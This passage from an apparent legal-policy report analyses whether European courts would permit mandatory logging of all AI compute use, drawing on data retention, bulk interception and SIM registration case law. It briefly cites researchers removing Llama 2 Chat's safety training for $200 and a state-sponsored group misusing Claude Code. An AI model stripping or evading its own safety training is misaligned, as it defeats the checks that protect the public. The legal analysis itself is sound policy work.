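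The ruling left the registers and the authorities' access to them in place, whereas in the phone cases storage itself was the main problem. The difference is probably that a register of owners records a few fixed facts about each person rather than their daily behaviour, and covers only people who have chosen to hold a large stake in a company.

A register of who owns large groups of chips would fairly closely resemble the register of companies' beneficial owners in the Sovim case. If access were limited to regulators, the European rulings on tax and ownership records would generally favour it. If the state published the register with the names of individual owners, the Sovim ruling would be a serious obstacle, and publication could also help thieves find the chips.

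### The freedom to conduct a business

Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business for all companies, whatever their names, including a cloud firm required to keep the log. But the CJEU gives governments more room to limit this freedom than to limit privacy. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), it upheld a rule requiring a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let rivals show short extracts, charging them no more than the technical cost of access. The court held that Article 16 permits "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest.

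*Scarlet Extended* (2011) limits what courts can order companies to do. A Belgian organisation representing composers and other authors wanted a court to make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for illegal music sharing, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. The CJEU held that such an order would seriously infringe the provider's freedom to conduct its business because it would require a complicated, costly and permanent computer system.

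The moderate version of blanket logging would probably cost cloud firms much less, since they already keep most of the data for billing and would mainly have to store it for longer and answer requests. Companies that run their own chips might have a stronger objection, because they do not bill their internal users and might have to build a logging system from nothing. Small firms would also pay more per customer. Even so, the aim of a compute law would probably be more important than protecting music royalties, and the state could weaken the objection by paying part of the cost.

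The CJEU has not tested this reasoning on data retention. *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU* argues that the Court had been "entirely oblivious" to Article 16, although retention can be expensive and affects how providers run their businesses. The criticism is partly fair. The Court did not need to consider another right when it struck down a law for violating privacy, but in 2020 it allowed some general retention, and the burden on companies could have mattered there. Companies can therefore still raise the argument against a compute law, but there is no precedent for how much weight it would carry.

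### Trade secrets

A compute log could be commercially sensitive even if it contained nothing about an individual. A rival that learned a developer had rented 20,000 chips from March to June could guess when the developer's next model would appear and roughly how much it had cost to train. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets covers information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. Many developers' records of chip use would meet this definition.

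However, the directive expressly leaves in force laws that require disclosure to the authorities in the public interest, so a company cannot rely on it to refuse to give such information to the state. It mainly protects companies against competitors and others who obtain or use the information unlawfully. EU officials also have a treaty duty not to disclose business secrets, and the CJEU treats their protection as a general principle of EU law.

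For trade secrets, the main question is who can read the log and what happens if it leaks. Access by a national regulator with a small, accountable staff would be fairly easy to defend. The MIRI draft would be harder to defend, because foreign governments would take part in verification. A duty of confidentiality would give a European developer limited protection if the official who broke it worked for a government that wanted its own companies to catch up.

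## The European Court of Human Rights on bulk surveillance and customer registration

The EU Court of Justice's rulings bind only the EU and its member countries. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 states, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway, and has been readier to accept mass surveillance if the law controls it closely. It has allowed intelligence agencies to intercept communications in bulk, and it let Germany make phone companies record the identity of every customer. But in 2024 it took a position close to the EU court's ban on storing everyone's phone records.

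### How the court reviews surveillance

Under Article 8(2) of the Convention, a surveillance law must pass tests of legality, legitimate aim and necessity. Governments rarely fail the legitimate aim test, because almost any surveillance law serves national security or the prevention of crime.

To meet the requirement of clear law, a state must indicate in its law what kinds of suspicion or threat could lead to phone tapping, but it does not have to warn a suspect before the police tap his phone. In challenges to secret surveillance laws, the court examines legality and necessity together, according to *Mass surveillance*, a factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, updated in August 2025. A clearly worded power can therefore still fail if it lacks safeguards against abuse.

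A measure is necessary if it meets a "pressing social need" and strikes a fair balance between public and private interests. States have some discretion in judging this, known as the margin of appreciation. The margin is narrower when a measure intrudes deeply on people's intimate lives, and wider when European states disagree about how to deal with a problem. European states have no settled practice on monitoring compute, so a government that wanted to do it could benefit from a wider margin.

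### Bulk interception in the United Kingdom and Sweden

An intelligence agency intercepts communications in bulk by tapping the cables or radio signals that carry international traffic and searching what it collects. Unlike a retention law, this gives the state itself a copy of the data, including content. The Strasbourg court noted in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* that at least seven European states officially did this in 2021.

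The court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, delivered that judgment on the same day as *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. It held that bulk interception does not in itself breach the Convention. States have a wide margin in deciding that they need it against serious external threats, but a narrower one in how they operate it. The court divided the process into four stages:

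1. The agency intercepts communications and the data about them, and stores them initially.
2. Its computers search the material using *selectors*, such as an email address or a phone number.
3. Analysts examine what the search has found.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them with others.

The intrusion grows at each stage. If an agency copies a million emails, searches them for one address and deletes the rest, the interference is fairly slight for most of the senders but much greater for the person whose emails reach an analyst.

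The court therefore requires "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve the operation at the outset, the authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and there must be independent supervision and later review. To decide whether a system meets this standard, the court asks whether national law clearly defines eight things:

1. the grounds on which the authorities may approve bulk interception
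2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications
3. the procedure for approval
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing it to others
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and the rules on deletion
7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about breaches
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what powers it has

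The judges weigh these criteria together, so a strong safeguard can partly make up for a weak one. The United Kingdom had an independent commissioner and a tribunal open to anyone who suspected interception, but these did not outweigh three defects: no independent body approved the warrants, warrant applications did not have to state which categories of selector the agencies would use, and the agencies needed no prior internal approval to search for a particular person. The system also violated journalists' freedom of expression, partly because an agency could deliberately search for a journalist's messages without the approval of a judge or similar body.

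The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). But they were assessing older rules, which the UK had since updated through the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, as Voorhoof (2021) notes in *Case Law Strasbourg Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*.

Sweden's system met most of the requirements but failed by 15 votes to 2, as the court reported in *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). Swedish law did not require officials to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners. Later review was also inadequate, because the inspectorate had a dual role and did not give reasoned decisions. Finally, Sweden lacked a clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data. This could matter for compute monitoring, because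 many log entries would concern only companies, and a government could not safely assume that it may keep them forever.

The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticised the British judgment for no longer treating access to data as a separate interference. The concern was reasonable, because a government can more easily argue that strict rules on access excuse collecting everything if collection and access form one continuous process. But in its later cases on phone records, the court again described access as a further interference.

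### Registering SIM card buyers

Compulsory registration of phone customers is the nearest precedent for identifying people who rent chips. In 2004 Germany began requiring phone companies to record the identity of all their customers, including buyers of prepaid SIM cards, whose names the companies did not need because these customers paid in advance. Patrick Breyer, who later collected the Belgian crime figures, and Jonas Breyer, both users of prepaid cards, challenged the law.

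In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by six votes to one, a German law requiring phone companies to store each customer's phone number, name, address, date of birth and contract date. The companies deleted the data at the end of the calendar year after the contract ended. For example, the data of a customer who cancelled in January 2008 would have stayed on file until the end of 2009.

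The court considered the interference "not trivial" but "of a rather limited nature" (paragraph 95). The data included nothing highly personal and no record of individual calls, and nobody could use them to build a profile of a customer or track their movements (paragraph 92). The applicants compared the register to the EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive, which had also covered everybody. The court replied that the Directive applied to traffic and location data, and found the register more like the SIM card details in *Ministerio Fiscal*. In its view, a register of the whole population is not a serious interference if each entry reveals very little.

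Disagreement among European states also widened Germany's margin of appreciation. Of the 34 states surveyed for the court, 15 required companies to store such data, and none let the authorities keep their own database of subscribers (paragraph 58).

The applicants argued that criminals could give false names or use foreign SIM cards, and that nobody had shown that registration reduced crime. Germany did find a considerable amount of false data in the companies' records, and it introduced compulsory identity checks in 2016. But the judges held that possible evasion did not cast doubt on the law's overall usefulness (paragraph 90). A government could use the same argument to defend a registration requirement for cloud customers, even if some registered under false names.

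The court was fairly relaxed about access. Germany's Federal Network Agency could search the companies' records automatically, without their noticing, on behalf of the police, the intelligence services and several other bodies. In 2008 the authorities queried 26.6 million data sets in this way, or about 73,000 a day. No judge had to approve a search. Several safeguards nevertheless satisfied the court:

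- An authority needed its own legal power to request the data, in addition to the law that let the agency release them.
- It had to delete any data it did not need.
- The agency logged every search, and independent data protection authorities could check the logs.

The court held that for such a limited set of data, the level of review was important but not decisive (paragraph 103).

Judge Carlo Ranzoni dissented. In discussing how serious the interference was, he quoted a passage that treats a subscriber's name as "inextricably connected" to the content it helps to explain. For example, if someone asks for advice about their illness in an anonymous online forum, police who can link a name to the post learn who is ill.

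Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had considered a similar argument when it upheld the register in 2012. It reasoned that the register only adds a name to something the authorities have already learned another way, and that any further intrusion needs its own legal basis. This reasoning is convincing for the register alone, but it depends on the law limiting what other records the authorities can get.

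Vermeulen (2020), a researcher at Ghent University, accuses the majority of "conveniently" citing Luxembourg case law that suited it, but disagrees with Ranzoni about the result. Patrick Breyer's *No right to anonymous communications* calls the ruling a black day for whistleblowers and people in need of advice. The judges did not decide whether freedom of expression includes a right to communicate anonymously (paragraph 62), so a future applicant could still argue that it does.

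A register of cloud customers' names, addresses and contract dates would closely resemble the German one. It might even be easier to defend, because people rent chips mainly to compute rather than to communicate in confidence. But *Breyer* gives much less support to a log of when each customer ran a job and on how many chips. Such a log records individual events, and the Court upheld the German register partly because it contained no such records.

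### Storing everyone's phone records

In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the Strasbourg court applied its safeguards for secret surveillance to stored phone and internet records. The applicants, two lawyers and two organisations, did not allege that the authorities had looked at their data, according to the court's *Information Note on the Court's case-law 258* (2022). The judges still held that storage alone interfered with the applicants' rights.

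Bulgaria had improved its law in 2015, after the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive. It still lost at the European Court of Human Rights, mainly because of weak controls on access. The approval procedure could not ensure that the authorities obtained data only when necessary, and oversight could not effectively detect abuse. The law also set no clear deadline for destroying data used in criminal cases, and people had no effective remedy. The judges did not decide whether Bulgaria could make companies store everyone's data.

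The Court considered mandatory retention of phone data in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024). The applicant was a judge suspected of taking bribes, and the police had used court orders to obtain 14 months of his phone records. He argued that the phone companies should not have had all those records. Slovenia's law, based on the EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive, required the companies to store every customer's call and location data for 14 months. Its purposes ranged from criminal investigations to protecting the state's political and economic interests.

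The court accepted, without any statistics, that such records could be of considerable importance to the police (paragraph 135). It also accepted that the law was clear, since anyone in Slovenia could foresee that companies were storing their data. But a clear rule that everybody's data must be stored was not enough (paragraph 138). The law did not limit storage to what its purposes required, and the court said national law should define the measure's scope and provide a procedure for ordering or reviewing it (paragraph 139).

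Slovenia's courts had focused on the orders that gave the police access to the data. The European Court of Human Rights held that these safeguards could not make the storage lawful, and cited the EU Court of Justice's judgment on the German law in support (paragraph 143). Because storing the data breached Article 8, so did the police's access to it and use of it (paragraph 144).

In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), summarised in the joint factsheet, the court went a little further. Polish police and intelligence services had permanent, direct access to stored data without the companies' knowledge. The judges objected both to that access and to the storage of data about people with no connection to crime. The Luxembourg court had made the same objection to storage in 2014.

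The two courts' positions are now close but not identical. The Luxembourg court rejects general retention for fighting crime, even with excellent safeguards. In *Škoberne*, the Strasbourg court faulted the absence of any mechanism for keeping storage within limits. A government could argue that a law would supply that mechanism if it required an independent body to decide regularly whether general storage was still necessary. The argument is weaker after *Pietrzak*, but the access rules in that case were so extreme that it is hard to know how the court would treat a more careful law.

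In a later case, *Schuller v. Slovenia* (2025), the European Court did not object to a court order requiring companies to hand over phone records for specific numbers over three months. The order dated from 2005, when Slovenia had not yet introduced general retention and companies could store data only under particular conditions, such as for billing. A man convicted of attempted murder complained about the records, but three judges unanimously rejected his complaint as manifestly ill-founded that December.

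By analogy, an investigator with a court order could probably obtain a cloud firm's billing records on named customers without much difficulty. The decision is not a strong precedent, because the applicant relied on the wrong version of the law and did not argue against the rules on commercial storage.

An unlawful intrusion does not automatically make a trial unfair, since the Convention protects privacy and fair trials under separate articles. In *Macharik v. the Czech Republic* (2025), the court found that a trial had respected the rights of the defence even though the police had obtained evidence unlawfully. The evidence was reliable, and the defendant had been able to oppose its use before four levels of court.

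### Weakening encryption for everyone

Two days before *Škoberne*, the court ruled on a much more intrusive law in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia required internet messaging companies to store records of all communications for a year and their content for six months. The companies also had to give the authorities whatever they needed to decrypt the messages. According to the US digital rights group EFF, Russia's security service, the FSB, then ordered Telegram to help it decrypt messages. A Telegram user complained to the court.

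With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them. The court accepted the applicant's argument that Telegram could not provide keys for particular suspects without affecting all its users. It also warned that a deliberate weakness, or *backdoor*, would make "routine, general and indiscriminate surveillance" technically possible and that criminals could exploit it (quoted in Nexus Security's *The European Court of Human Rights highlights the significance of encryption*).

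The judges recognised that criminals also use encryption, but held that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate because it could weaken encryption for everyone. They also objected to the storage of everyone's messages and to equipment that let the security services access the data without court approval.

Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) reads the judgment as a message to other European governments that are considering backdoors. That reading seems right for any method that affects all users. The ruling would be a smaller obstacle if engineers found a way to decrypt one suspect's messages while leaving everyone else's secure.

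A compute log that records only customers, chips and hours would not raise this problem, because keeping it requires no decryption. A duty to inspect what customers are running could raise it, for instance if a law required cloud firms or chipmakers to build a way around confidential computing's encryption into every machine. The same objection would then apply, because the law would also affect customers who had never trained a large model.

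### Where the two courts differ

The table compares the two courts on questions that could arise in a case about compute.

| Question | Court of Justice (Luxembourg) | European Court of Human Rights (Strasbourg) |
|---|---|---|
| May the state store customers' identities without targeting? | Yes | Yes, with safeguards |
| May it make companies store everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime? | No | Not under a law that does nothing to limit the storage |
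| May intelligence agencies receive everyone's data in bulk? | Not by ordering companies to send them all traffic and location data | Yes, through their own interception with end-to-end safeguards |
| Can a prosecutor approve police access to phone records? | No | Yes, at least where a court can review it later |
| How well must a foreign recipient protect personal data? | To an essentially equivalent standard | Well enough to prevent abuse, but not necessarily as well as the sender |

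The fourth row comes from two judgments in the joint factsheet. In *Ben Faiza v. France* (2018), police investigating a large drug trafficking operation had obtained phone records with a prosecutor's approval. The Strasbourg court considered it sufficient that a criminal court could review the request and exclude the evidence. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the Luxembourg court held that a prosecutor is not independent enough to approve access, because prosecutors also direct investigations and bring cases.

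The Strasbourg court still requires some protection when a state sends intercepted material abroad. The state's law must set out when it may share the material, and the recipient must store it securely and restrict further disclosure. Sharing with foreign intelligence services also needs independent control. A treaty that gave the United States and China access to European compute records would probably have a better chance of meeting these conditions than of passing the Luxembourg test.

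The British tribunal in *Privacy International* had already found the bulk transfers to the intelligence agencies compatible with the Convention. But it identified four requirements in the Luxembourg court's 2016 ruling that seemed to go further than the Convention: limits on untargeted access, approval before access, later notice to the people affected, and storage inside the EU.

Governments have tried to use the more permissive Strasbourg rulings to loosen the Luxembourg ones. In the 2022 case on Germany's retention law, several cited *Big Brother Watch* and *Centrum för rättvisa*. The Luxembourg judges replied that those cases concerned the interception of international communications, not the domestic storage of everyone's records. They added that the Convention sets only a minimum for the Charter, as recounted in *Škoberne* (paragraph 88).

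The Strasbourg court is stricter mainly in that it reviews more activities, including interception that an agency carries out with its own equipment. The Convention also gives companies broader protection than the Charter, and in *Ekimdzhiev* the court held that storing communications data interfered with the two organisations' right to respect for their correspondence. A corporate cloud customer whose name does not identify a person might therefore have a better chance of being heard in Strasbourg.

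The two courts' rulings also have different effects. A national court in the EU must refuse to apply a law that conflicts with EU law, so a company or customer can often rely on the Luxembourg rulings in domestic courts. For example, heise online's *Czech Republic* reports that the Czech Supreme Court ruled against indiscriminate data retention. A Strasbourg judgment requires the losing state to remedy the breach but does not itself annul the law.

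Since leaving the EU, the United Kingdom has to satisfy only the Strasbourg court, and applicants have lost an argument that once helped them. In *Big Brother Watch*, the court found that the rules on obtaining data from phone companies were not "in accordance with the law" because they conflicted with EU law, which then took priority over British law. A challenge to a British compute log would now have to rely on the Convention's own requirements.

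Foreign customers could bring this challenge too. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the court held that two people living abroad could complain about British interception, because the interference happened where the agencies intercepted and searched the messages. A researcher in Boston who rented chips in a London data centre could probably make the same argument about a log kept there.

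States outside the EU still have an indirect reason to follow the Luxembourg rulings. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a country if the European Commission has declared its data protection adequate. The Commission may do so only if that protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Luxembourg court applied this requirement to the United States when it struck down a Commission decision in 2015, and it scrutinised US surveillance again in 2020. A British or Swiss law that required logging everyone's computing could put that country's adequacy decision at risk, even if the Strasbourg court upheld the law.

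## Whether logging all computation could pass

Suppose an EU country adopted the moderate version of blanket logging described earlier, under which cloud firms and companies that run their own chips would keep for a year a record of every user's identity, the chips they used and their session times. Below, a point is *settled* if a court has decided it in terms broad enough to cover compute, *likely* if the rulings lean clearly one way, and *open* if they do not.

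### Whether the rulings reach rented chips

Most of the retention rulings interpret the ePrivacy Directive, which applies to electronic communications services. For years EU law defined these as services that consist "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" over a network. In 2019 the CJEU considered whether Gmail met that definition. Gmail splits messages into packets and sends them over the open internet, but the judges did not think this was enough, according to SCL's *CJEU*, a note on the ruling. Chip rental fits the definition less well than email does, because the customer is mainly paying for processing.

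The definition is less clear than the Gmail ruling suggests. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union described web-based email as a service that does mainly convey signals. It cited the Gmail ruling in support (paragraph 205), though it is hard to see how that ruling supports the point. A newer telecoms code has since added email and messaging to the definition by name but kept the old wording as a catch-all. Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), a US law firm, thought it was still unclear when other online services would fall under the catch-all. Even so, renting out chips probably does not fall under it.

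The case law would still bind a government. Under paragraph 202 of the 2020 judgment, a retention duty outside the ePrivacy Directive falls under the GDPR instead, and the same articles of the Charter govern both. Article 23(1) of the GDPR allows a country to restrict people's data rights only by "a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a measure must be strictly necessary (paragraph 210), and that its findings on phone and internet data apply to Article 23 with the necessary changes (paragraph 211).

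A logging law that covers personal data is subject to a proportionality test, even if the government argues that it needs no exception because Article 6 of the GDPR lets a firm process personal data to comply with a legal duty. Article 6 also requires the law that creates the duty to be proportionate to its aim.

It is unsettled whether the ban on general retention also applies to compute logs. The hosting firms in the 2020 case had to keep data identifying anyone who had contributed to the content of their services. A court could reasonably treat a compute log as a smaller intrusion, because it links a named person to a machine rather than to something she published.

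Data protection regulators would probably resist the distinction. González Vidal and Mildebrath report that the European Data Protection Board warned against requiring all current and future "data handlers" to retain data, because this might amount to mass surveillance. The Board was commenting on plans for police access to data, but a logging duty on every cloud firm and chip owner comes close to what it described.

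### How much a compute log reveals

Sastry and colleagues point out that computation is now part of nearly everything people do, so monitoring it could expose private matters. This objection is stronger against logging all computers than against logging AI chips in data centres, which they estimate made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. For those chips, the intrusion depends mostly on which fields the log contains.

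The table compares two logs for three invented users. A *billing log* records only the account and the chip-hours used each month. A *job log* also records the name the user gave each job, the AI models the job called and the time.

| User | Billing log | Job log |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance journalist | 40 chip-hours in March | Ran a speech-to-text model on "ministry_tapes" at 11 p.m., then a Farsi translation model |
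| Fertility clinic | 1,900 chip-hours in March | Ran an embryo-grading model at 9.10 a.m., when one couple had an appointment |
| Student | 90 chip-hours in April | Used a companion chatbot on one chip from 1 to 4 a.m. every night in April |

The billing log reveals about as much as an electricity bill. The Strasbourg court held in *Ferrieri and Bonassisa* that bank records do not merit enhanced protection, and chip-hours reveal less than a list of payments. A court would probably not consider this log a serious interference.

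The job log is closer to phone records, and a court would probably find the interference serious. The log could lead an investigator to the journalist's source, and the CJEU has already said that retention may deter whistleblowers. The field for job names is also a problem because users can type anything into it. The CJEU rejected a free-text heading as too vague when the EU planned to send passenger records to Canada. Model names will also reveal more as models become more specialised. A record that someone used a model for checking moles suggests a worry about skin cancer, while a record of general chatbot use reveals little about the person.

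The moderate log lies between these two, because it records when each session starts and ends. If the student opened three sessions a day, a year's log would contain 2,190 start and end times, compared with 12 monthly totals in the billing log. The times would show roughly when she worked and when she was away, but not whom she talked to or where she went, the details that made phone records so revealing. It is an open question whether session times alone allow "precise conclusions" about a person's private life, and a government could reasonably argue that they do not.

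A loosely drafted law could easily undermine that argument. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud firms may hold the user's language, device, time zone and login addresses, as well as cookies describing websites the user has visited. A duty to keep "customer information" could cover all of these, so the law would need a short, closed list of fields.

The number of people affected also matters. The 2006 Data Retention Directive covered almost everyone in Europe, whereas few people rent AI chips. But the CJEU also called the screening of air passengers a serious interference, even though many people seldom fly. Compute logging would affect far more people if "users" included everyone who talks to a chatbot running on a company's chips. Heim and colleagues exclude firms that only offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. Legislators drafting a law on "all users"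 would have to decide whether to exclude them too.

### When the log is personal data

The GDPR protects information about an identified or identifiable person. That covers everything in the journalist's and the student's logs, including the chip-hours, but not the clinic's monthly total, which describes an organisation. An employee's username in the clinic's job log is still personal data, and an entry that someone could trace to a patient is health data, which the GDPR protects more strongly.

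Replacing customers' names with random numbers would not take the log outside the GDPR while the cloud firm kept the list linking numbers to customers, which it must do to send bills. The EU is now negotiating changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names. That position could still change in negotiations with the European Parliament.

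### The best case for logging everybody

If the government aimed to punish unlicensed training, and the court found the interference serious, the law would almost certainly fail, because the CJEU has refused to allow general retention even to fight the most serious crimes. The government would therefore have a better chance if it invoked national security, but it would have to show that the danger is exceptional and that monitoring only large users would miss it.

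To show how serious the danger is, a state defending the logging requirement could cite Sastry and colleagues, who argue that controls in advance are justified where no one could compensate for the harm afterwards. An engineered pandemic would cause such harm, whereas a state can fine a company that pollutes a river and make it pay for the cleanup.

The argument about small users rests on evidence that modest amounts of compute can matter:

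- AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Sastry and colleagues worry that a similarly small model could help someone design a pathogen.
- Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.
- Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as 1,000 times more training compute would have. At that extreme, a run of 10²² FLOP could match one of 10²⁵, the AI Act's threshold.
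- Users can also get more out of a finished model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text for each answer.

President Biden's 2023 order reflected the first of these points by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A government could argue that blanket logging only extends this reasoning.

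### AI risk as a threat to national security

The CJEU's definition of national security does not require a human enemy with a political cause. An AI-designed pathogen or an attack that shut down the power grid would fit. A court would likely accept danger from AI as a possible ground for logging computation. It is an open question whether the threat is now "genuine and present or foreseeable".

When the threat is terrorism, an intelligence agency can show a judge failed plots, arrests and intercepted messages. For AI, a court would probably want equally specific evidence, such as tests in which a model helped untrained people plan a dangerous experiment, or intelligence that a group was trying to build such a model. Evidence of misuse would be the easiest to produce. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code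 in autumn 2025. Evidence for the gravest danger, that people lose control of an AI system altogether, would be much harder to produce.

Experts disagree deeply about that danger. Scher and colleagues drafted the MIRI treaty because they fear human extinction. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have also warned of it, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed the fear. Sastry, Bengio and their 17 co-authors say in their paper that they differ significantly over which compute controls, if any, would be desirable.

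Disagreement about a threat need not defeat the government's case, because a threat can be foreseeable without being certain. EU law also has a precautionary principle, which lets lawmakers restrict a product before scientists agree that it is harmful. It is unclear whether judges would extend that principle to keeping records about people.

A bigger difficulty for the government is that it could not use the risk of extinction to justify logging small runs, such as a student's coursework. People who fear extinction mostly fear the largest systems, and the MIRI draft leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. The evidence about small runs mainly concerns misuse, such as help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Misuse could still be catastrophic, but the government would have to prove that danger separately.

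### A temporary exception and a decades-long ban

The MIRI treaty might last for decades, whereas each order under the national security exception must have a foreseeable end. Twenty years of logging would take 20 consecutive one-year orders, each requiring proof that the threat was still serious.

The CJEU distinguished threats to national security from serious crime partly because the risk of crime is general and permanent. The danger from AI, as supporters of a long ban describe it, looks permanent too. It would last as long as chips and technical knowledge were widely available and nobody could reliably control the most powerful systems.

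A government could answer by tying each renewal to facts that change. For instance, the reviewing court might ask whether freely available models could now help to make a pathogen, or whether developers had found safeguards that work. Those questions are more precise than whether terrorism remains a threat, so the review could be more demanding than the French one. But if officials expected the same answer for 20 years, they could hardly call the logging exceptional. France and Denmark have in effect kept data retention orders in force permanently, so a national court might tolerate permanent logging, but the CJEU is likely to object to a scheme designed to be permanent.

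The exception would also be hard to use for an EU-wide scheme. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU probably could not adopt a logging law on that ground. Each government would have to show a serious threat to its own country. If Germany ordered logging and the Dutch government saw no threat, a developer could avoid logging by renting chips in Amsterdam. An EU law would have to pursue another aim, such as public security, for which the CJEU has so far allowed only targeted retention of traffic and location data.

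### Whether the log would work

Suitability is an easy test to meet, and blanket logging would probably meet it. After an attack, a log could help investigators find out who had rented the chips. Heim and colleagues list this kind of tracing among the main uses of cloud records. Courts have not found data retention unsuitable just because people can evade it with anonymous phones or false names, so hidden chips would not make logging unsuitable either.

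However, the log would work worst on the small runs that are supposed to justify it. $200 buys roughly 36 hours on an H100 at the price Sastry and colleagues use, about $5.60 an hour. The moderate log would record someone stripping the safety training from a model as a customer who used one chip for a day and a half, and would record someone making an animated film or training a model to recognise birdsong the same way. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute controls in general could not reliably reach the hardware needed for such small models, some of which run on a phone.

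The job log would distinguish these customers better, at least until they learned to give their jobs innocuous names. The version that is easiest to justify on privacy grounds is therefore the least useful against small users.

Tracing someone afterwards is also little help if the harm is irreversible. To prevent it, the authorities would have to search everyone's records for suspicious patterns beforehand. The 2020 judgment allows that kind of automated analysis of traffic and location data only during a serious threat to national security, so a government that stored the logs might not be allowed to search them in time.

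### Whether narrower measures would do

Under strict necessity, a challenger would list the milder options and ask why they were not enough. The list would be long:

- The state could make cloud firms register all their customers' identities, which both courts have allowed for phone users.
- It could rely on the billing records that firms already keep, and freeze them when a suspicion arises.
- It could apply stricter rules to a dangerous type of work, as the US order did for biological data, rather than to everyone who rents a chip.
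- It could log companies only, and limit how many chips an individual may rent without registering as a business. The Charter gives companies much less protection for their data.
- It could require reports only above a threshold of size.

Many of the challenger's best quotations would come from people who favour monitoring compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing altogether as their first safeguard. They calculated in 2024 that renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, far beyond the means of any consumer, university laboratory or start-up. Heim and colleagues write that scale is a strong first filter that lets a cloud firm ignore the vast majority of jobs on its machines. They also propose standardising reports so that someone can combine them across firms to detect developers who split their work. That might not catch a developer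 who used hundreds of tiny accounts, but it would narrow the gap that blanket logging is meant to fill.

A government could fairly reply that each of these narrower measures misses something. If its aim were fighting crime and the interference were serious, that reply would fail even if it were true, because the CJEU has held that general retention stays unlawful even where a national court finds it essential. If the aim were national security, it is unsettled whether the reply would succeed. The CJEU requires each general retention order to be strictly necessary, but it has not said that a state must try targeted retention first. A reviewing court that took this requirement seriously would ask what the narrower measures had missed.

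### Whether separated storage would rescue the law

Storing different kinds of data separately, which the CJEU accepted for IP addresses in the Hadopi case, is probably the most promising option for a government that wants to log everybody. A cloud firm could keep names in one system and session records, labelled with random numbers, in another. Its systems would allow only one kind of query, such as finding who rented a certain cluster on the night of 3 March.

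Storing records separately from users' identities might suit compute better than phones. A phone's location history can identify its owner even without a name, but a list of session times could belong to almost anyone. The European Data Protection Board objected to extending the Hadopi judgment to more revealing data, which may not include session times. Separation would do little to protect people in the job log, however, because a job name alone can identify the user or a patient.

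The law is unsettled on whether separation can extend beyond IP addresses. Support for extending it comes from Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in the Belgian case, and that opinion does not bind the judges.

Separated logs would also be less useful. They would help an investigator who already knew which cluster somebody had used for a crime, but they would not easily show that 300 small accounts belonged to one developer, because that requires comparing names, payment details and login addresses across accounts. Software could search the unnamed session records for matching patterns and request names only when it found some, but that would mean automatically searching everyone's data.

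Separating the stored data also doesn't show that a log is needed. In the Hadopi case, the judges allowed providers to store IP addresses partly because there may be no other way to identify someone who commits an offence online. A state that already had a customer register and billing records would struggle to argue that it also needed a log of all computation to identify offenders.

### Balance and the likely outcome

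At the balancing step, the court should weigh the harm to users against how much logging reduces the danger of a catastrophe, even though the government would emphasize the catastrophe's size. That reduction may be small if the logs of a bioweapons project and a birdsong project look alike. The court would also have to count the risk that someone steals the records. Sastry and colleagues warn that collections of information about compute use would attract criminals.

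The EU Court of Justice would probably treat the three logs differently. It could well uphold the billing log, even for fighting crime, if the log had a closed list of fields and controls on access. That log would add little to the records cloud firms already keep and would mainly affect companies that run their own chips. The court would likely reject the job log for any purpose except perhaps a short emergency, and even then it could reject the log because of its free-text field.

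The ruling on the moderate log is the hardest to predict. The log is more likely to fail than to pass as a permanent measure against crime. The government might persuade the court that session times reveal little, but it would still have to explain why it needed them from customers who could not train a dangerous model in a lifetime. Separated storage would improve the log's chances, and they would improve further if the judges followed Szpunar. The log could survive as a one-year security measure backed by specific evidence and a binding review, but it would be unlikely to survive as a way to enforce a decades-long ban.

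A law requiring all computation to be logged would have somewhat better prospects in Strasbourg, and so in a country such as the United Kingdom, if it made an independent body decide each year whether logging is still necessary and which users it should cover. A body that applied this test properly might well begin by exempting the smallest users.

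## Whether threshold-based monitoring could pass

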